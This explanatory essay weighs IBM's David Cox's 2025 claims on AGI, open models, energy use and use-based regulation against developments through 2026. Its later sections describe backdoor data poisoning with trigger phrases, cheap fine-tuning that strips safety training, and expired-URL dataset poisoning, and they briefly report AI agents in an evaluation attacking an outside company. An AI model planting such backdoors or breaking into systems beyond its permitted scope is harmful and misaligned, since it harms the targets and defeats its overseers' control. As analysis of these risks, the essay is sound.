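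If factual knowledge per parameter had grown as fast as other abilities, newer models should have scored about 1.3 percentage points higher than older ones of the same size for each month between their releases. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a monthly difference of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on obscure facts depended on size and was highest in the largest models. So today's 7-billion-parameter model may reason as well as last year's 70-billion one, but it probably stores far fewer facts.

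Cox reasonably answers that a business can give a small model the documents it needs. He told Tech Brew that nobody needs a human resources chatbot that knows advanced physics. Looking things up works well when the program can identify the relevant documents, but less well for open-ended questions, where part of the skill is remembering that some obscure fact exists and bears on the problem.

The largest models also lead on long and varied work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable, the company's top general model, and about 21 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next model down. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so size may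 not be the whole explanation.

These results weaken Cox's conclusion that it is "foolish" to compete at the top because the lead soon disappears. When the index began, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. If a company waits a year for a cheap equivalent of today's best model, better models will be available by then, and for some work that delay matters a great deal. It doesn't matter for tasks like sorting invoices, and Cox was mostly talking about customers with that sort of work.

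### Cox's 2025 remarks and the AI of late 2026

At HumanX, Cox called language models "quite unreliable" and said their errors look surprisingly like right answers. Some of the best models are still unreliable in this way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. On the same measure, the firm's October figures were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The spread suggests that wrong guesses depend partly on choices developers make in training, and are less a fixed property of language models than Cox's remark implied.

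The ELIZA comparison has aged worse, at least in mathematics. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In December, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, another famous open question, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. ELIZA, which used a template to turn sentences into questions, could not prove theorems, though when Cox spoke it was reasonable to wonder whether models were reasoning or only sounding as if they were.

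Yet the Riemann proof is also the best support so far for Cox's way of working. Claude's argument was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had to trust the model, because an exact checker could catch its mistakes. Mellea applies the same principle to tasks as small as an office email. Most business tasks have no checker as strict as Lean, so IBM has to rely on models that are right 76 or 84 per cent of the time.

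The choice between AI as software and artificial general intelligence looks less stark than it did in 2025. The companies at the frontier put very capable general models inside software that checks them, and IBM has moved some way towards that approach. Cox told Tech Brew that IBM's customers did not want a model that was great at maths and spent 50 seconds on every question. But by August 2026, in IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, the company was promoting models that reason step by step before they act.

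Most of what Cox said about AGI was about what people should build, which can't be refuted by better models. Someone can accept every result of 2026 and still not want an independent entity with its own goals. Cox also didn't say that AGI was impossible or predict when it might arrive, so the new evidence doesn't contradict him on those points.

It does bear on some of his supporting claims. He said that solving humanity's hard problems would not require AGI, but that can't be tested if, as he argued, the term has no definition. If he meant that modest, specialised tools would be enough, the mathematics of 2026 counts against him, because general models did the work. The Lean proofs support his expectation that a lot of the progress would come from treating AI as software, though they used far more powerful models than he thought most people needed. He also dismissed the idea of AI getting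 loose as science fiction, which is harder to do after the year's incidents of agents breaking into other companies' systems.

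## From July 2025: Cox's case for open models and for regulating uses

Cox made his case to Congress at two hearings on AI in finance in 2025. He testified to a Senate Banking subcommittee on 30 July and a House Financial Services subcommittee on 18 September. He appeared as an IBM executive and wrote "we recommend" in both statements, so they give the company's position as well as his own.

### The risks Cox named

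Cox described three problems with language models in *Testimony of David Cox* (July 2025). The largest ones need so much computing power that they are expensive and strain energy supplies. Few developers fully disclose their training data, a complaint he had made at VB Transform a year earlier. And a bank that uses a model through a cloud service could lose control of its customers' data, a fear that had led some companies to ban such services.

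He then said that "one of the biggest risks" was that industry would adopt AI too slowly to gain the early benefits. By September, in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* (2025), he was calling slow adoption "perhaps the most consequential risk".

His evidence came from IBM, where he said AI and automation had saved employees an estimated 3.9 million hours in 2024, or about 14 hours each for a workforce of roughly 270,000. He did not estimate what a bank or its customers would lose by waiting. They might lose fairly little if small models soon catch up with large ones, as he forecast. IBM, which sells AI to companies, also has a commercial interest in their adopting it sooner.

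Another witness, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, told senators that insurers lacked the historical data to price AI's risks and that some were excluding those risks from policies, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*.

Both of Cox's lists leave out wrong answers, though in March he had told Krietzberg that language models were "quite unreliable". They also leave out misuse by criminals, which is the main objection to releasing weights.

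### Will computing outgrow the world's energy supply?

In both statements Cox cited estimates that computing could use more than the world's energy budget by 2040. He named no source, but the claim matches a chip-industry projection that Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040* traced to a 2015 industry roadmap. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research group, repeated the projection in its *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) to argue for computers a million times more efficient. The projection was a warning about what would happen if designs did not change.

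Current figures are nowhere near it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

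Electricity is only part of the energy people use. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, so the total is about 430 exajoules, or 120,000 TWh. Data centres would therefore account for less than 1 per cent of it in 2030. To overtake the total by 2040, even if nothing else grew, their energy use would have to increase 120-fold in ten years, or by 61 per cent every year. Their use grew by 17 per cent in 2025. Computing also includes phones and office computers, but they can't make up a difference that large.

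Cox's more modest point, that AI could strain infrastructure, is well supported. The agency reports slow grid connections and a shortage of gas turbines. It also found that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. These findings support his advice to use a small model when it is good enough for the task.

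### Three recommendations and a changed question

At both hearings, Cox recommended supporting open AI, regulating particular uses, and promoting transparency. As an example of regulating uses, he said a model that summarises SEC filings, the reports companies must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, should face different rules from one that trades autonomously.

The example works because the same model could do both jobs. If it misstates a company's debt in a summary, an analyst can check the filing, but if it makes trades based on the same mistake, it can lose a bank's money before anyone notices. A rule written for the model would be too strict for summaries or too lax for trading.

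On open models, he asked in July for encouragement and for collaboration between universities, industry and government. In September he asked Congress not to burden open development unduly or put open models at a disadvantage to proprietary ones. The wording on transparency changed more:

| | 30 July | 18 September |
|---|---|---|
| What firms need | to "understand exactly what data underpins their models" | to "have confidence in their models" |
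| What companies and regulators need | to know what data went into a system | confidence in the data's provenance and quality |
| What IBM discloses about Granite | how it trains the models and what data it uses | the "data processes involved" and its tools |
| First question that transparency should answer | "What data was used to train this model?" | "Can I test my model for accuracy?" |

The September version is firmer in that both enterprises and regulators "must be able to" answer the questions, whereas in July enterprises "should be able to apply best practices" to answer them. But it drops the request for disclosure, which Cox had made central to his case for openness. A customer can test a closed model for accuracy without learning anything about its data.

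The softening was probably deliberate, since it appears in several passages, but neither Cox nor IBM appears to have explained it. Cox's own views don't seem to have changed, since he again made disclosed data central to his argument three months later.

In the questions afterwards, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked how policymakers could tell whether AI was improving market oversight. A clip on Dailymotion shows Cox replying that government and business would have to work out measurements together, industry by industry. That fits with regulating uses, but it also means that many of the tests such regulation needs did not yet exist. When the House subcommittee's chairman asked whether AI needed a new regulatory regime, Cox and another witness said that Congress could build on existing rules and change them as needed, according to MFDF's *House Financial Services Subcommittee Holds Hearing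 on AI* (2025).

Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Confront Benefits of AI in Finance and Insurance Markets* (2025) also quotes Cox as opposing state-by-state regulation, but the attribution is doubtful. He doesn't take that position in either written statement, and the quoted concern with participation in markets would suit Tal Cohen, the president of Nasdaq, who testified at the same hearing.

### From "precision regulation" to regulatory capture

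IBM argued for use-based regulation in Congress two years before Cox made the same argument. In May 2023 its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, urged a Senate subcommittee to adopt "precision regulation" (*Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, 2023). She said people use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, and the rules for desks and airplanes depend on their use rather than on the wrench. She also rejected a six-month pause in AI development.

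Montgomery wanted more from the law than Cox later did. She proposed that companies assess the impact of high-risk systems and test them for bias, and that the law require developers to disclose their training data. Developers would have to disclose this data however their models were used, so IBM's original plan already regulated the technology a little. Cox's written recommendation also allows some regulation of the technology, because he asked Congress to regulate applications, "not just" the technology.

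At the same 2023 hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that government license the most capable models. Montgomery's written testimony does not discuss licensing, but IBM's Policy Lab opposed it that December. In a post quoted in Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, the lab argued that licences and other rules on the technology itself would limit open innovation and competition. This worry is reasonable because a developer who needs permission to release a model can't simply publish the weights, and a university is less able than a large company to pay for the process.

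At HumanX in March 2025, Cox connected this with warnings of extreme danger. He told Krietzberg that such warnings can lead to regulatory capture if people conclude that only a few companies can be trusted with the technology. He declined to comment on the motives of the people giving them, though he found the shift of attention "suspicious at some level". He thought laws restricting models above a certain size looked like capture, and preferred to update the existing rules for high-risk uses such as health care.

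Companies do sometimes use safety rules to keep out competitors, but a warning can serve its author's interests and still be correct. IBM is open to the same suspicion because it stands to gain from rules that favour open models, so the important question about any particular law is whom it burdens.

### Dangers that exist before any use

Use-based rules work best when the user is a bank or a hospital, which has a regulator and something to lose. They work poorly against a criminal who uses a model to break into computers and is already ignoring the law. Only the developer can test beforehand whether a model can do this and decide how to respond. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked an outside company, as the independent evaluator METR described that August.

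Several governments have therefore put duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports and applies the duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

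The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It sets rules for high-risk uses and also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the data summary, and they lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk.

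These laws don't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. They put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, and none of the three state laws requires a licence. They would also burden IBM little at present. California's law covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. IBM reported 832,102 chip-hours for Granite 3.0 8B. Even if each chip ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of the best chips of the time, training would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

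Cox's better reply is that size is a poor measure of danger. If small models catch up as fast as he predicts, a threshold based on training computation will soon fail to cover models with abilities it once covered. But his prediction also weakens the case for regulating only uses, because it means dangerous abilities will spread to models that almost anyone can run.

IBM said in the 2023 Policy Lab post that governments should regulate applications, whether a model is open or closed. Cox made his two statements before any of the three state laws was signed, and he mentions none of them. IBM has been more accommodating in Europe than its principle suggests. In 2025 it signed the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the EU's obligations for general-purpose models.

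### "Open Source Wins"

Cox made his fullest argument for openness in a short essay, "Open Source Wins", which appeared in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*. The essay is undated, but a companion newsletter, Data Points' *Readers’ highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part One*, places that issue in the week of 29 December 2025.

Cox compared some AI developers to Microsoft in the 1990s, which he said gave away Windows in developing countries to keep Linux from spreading there. In his view, free models with secret training data and a cap on users' revenue serve the same purpose. He wanted AI that nobody owns, that doesn't represent one company's values, and that outsiders can help shape.

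The first practical benefit Cox named was avoiding lock-in. A business that builds on a closed model depends on the owner to keep offering it at a price the business can afford. A business with the weights and a permissive licence can keep running the model whatever the developer does. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't depend on the developer disclosing its data. Disclosed data helps with his second benefit, customisation, since people can adapt a model more easily if they know how its developer made it.

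Shared control is harder to achieve because publishing a model doesn't give outsiders a say in the next version. The AI Alliance started Project Tapestry for this reason.

He also wrote that China and the United States don't trust each other's models, and that Europe trusts neither. He praised Chinese developers for "walking the walk" on openness. That praise is generous by his own standard, because Alibaba and DeepSeek scored low in the transparency index he cited in the same essay.

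### Can disclosure cure data poisoning?

Cox wrote that compromised data can easily poison a model, and that genuinely open development "solves that" because everyone knows what the training sets were and how the developer obtained them. He is right about the poisoning, and the problem is worse than most researchers had assumed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it, as many had thought. If so, large models would be hard to poison. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), was by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained a trigger phrase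 followed by gibberish. They wanted the model to behave normally until the phrase appeared in its input.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The attack was mild, since it only made the model produce nonsense, and the team did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to cause subtler behaviour or to affect much larger models.

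A list of datasets, which is roughly what IBM publishes, would not reveal 250 bad documents among billions of good ones. Publishing the documents themselves would help more, because if someone noticed a model misbehaving after a certain phrase, investigators could search for the phrase, find its source and check other models trained on the same text. But they would have to suspect something first, and an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody is likely to type by accident.

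Disclosure can also help attackers. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied public image datasets made up of lists of web addresses, some of which had expired. They calculated that an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses for $60 to control 0.01 per cent of the images in a major dataset, and then served altered images to anyone who downloaded it later. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each file lets users detect such a swap, but not images that were poisoned from the start.

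Disclosure also doesn't resolve distrust between governments. A suspicious government can inspect the data a developer publishes, but it can't easily confirm that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. The surest check is to repeat the training, which Cox once said few universities could afford. A government could afford to do this for some models, but it would then have trained its own model.

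### Weights that nobody can recall

In the September testimony Cox said that open-source AI was "not a liability but one of the strongest tools we have to manage risk". For the risks he had listed, he has a good case. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send customers' data to an outside vendor. It can test the model as much as it likes, and the developer can't alter the model without the bank's knowledge.

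The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned of different risks to everyone else: developers can't recall open weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody can monitor how people use the models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained Meta's model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on two tests.

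Cox's comparison with Linux fails here. When developers find a security hole in Linux, they publish a fix, and most users install it because the hole endangers them. Someone who wants to use a model to break into computers has no reason to install a safer version.

The usual answer is to measure a release's risk against what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), asking how much a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, and whether existing defences could cope with the added risk. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to judge this.

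Releasing Granite is easy to defend by this test, because much more capable models are already free to download. A release near the frontier is harder to defend. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Removing the material is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user who wants the ability back has to supply the missing knowledge. But The Next Web reported that October, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test. That was down from 90.5 per cent before the removal but far above its predecessor's 33.

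The test can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Each new model becomes part of what is already available, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test.

How much risk open models add depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Defenders can use the best closed models during those months to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an open model that can exploit them. That won't protect software that nobody updates, or help against dangers that have no quick fix, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.
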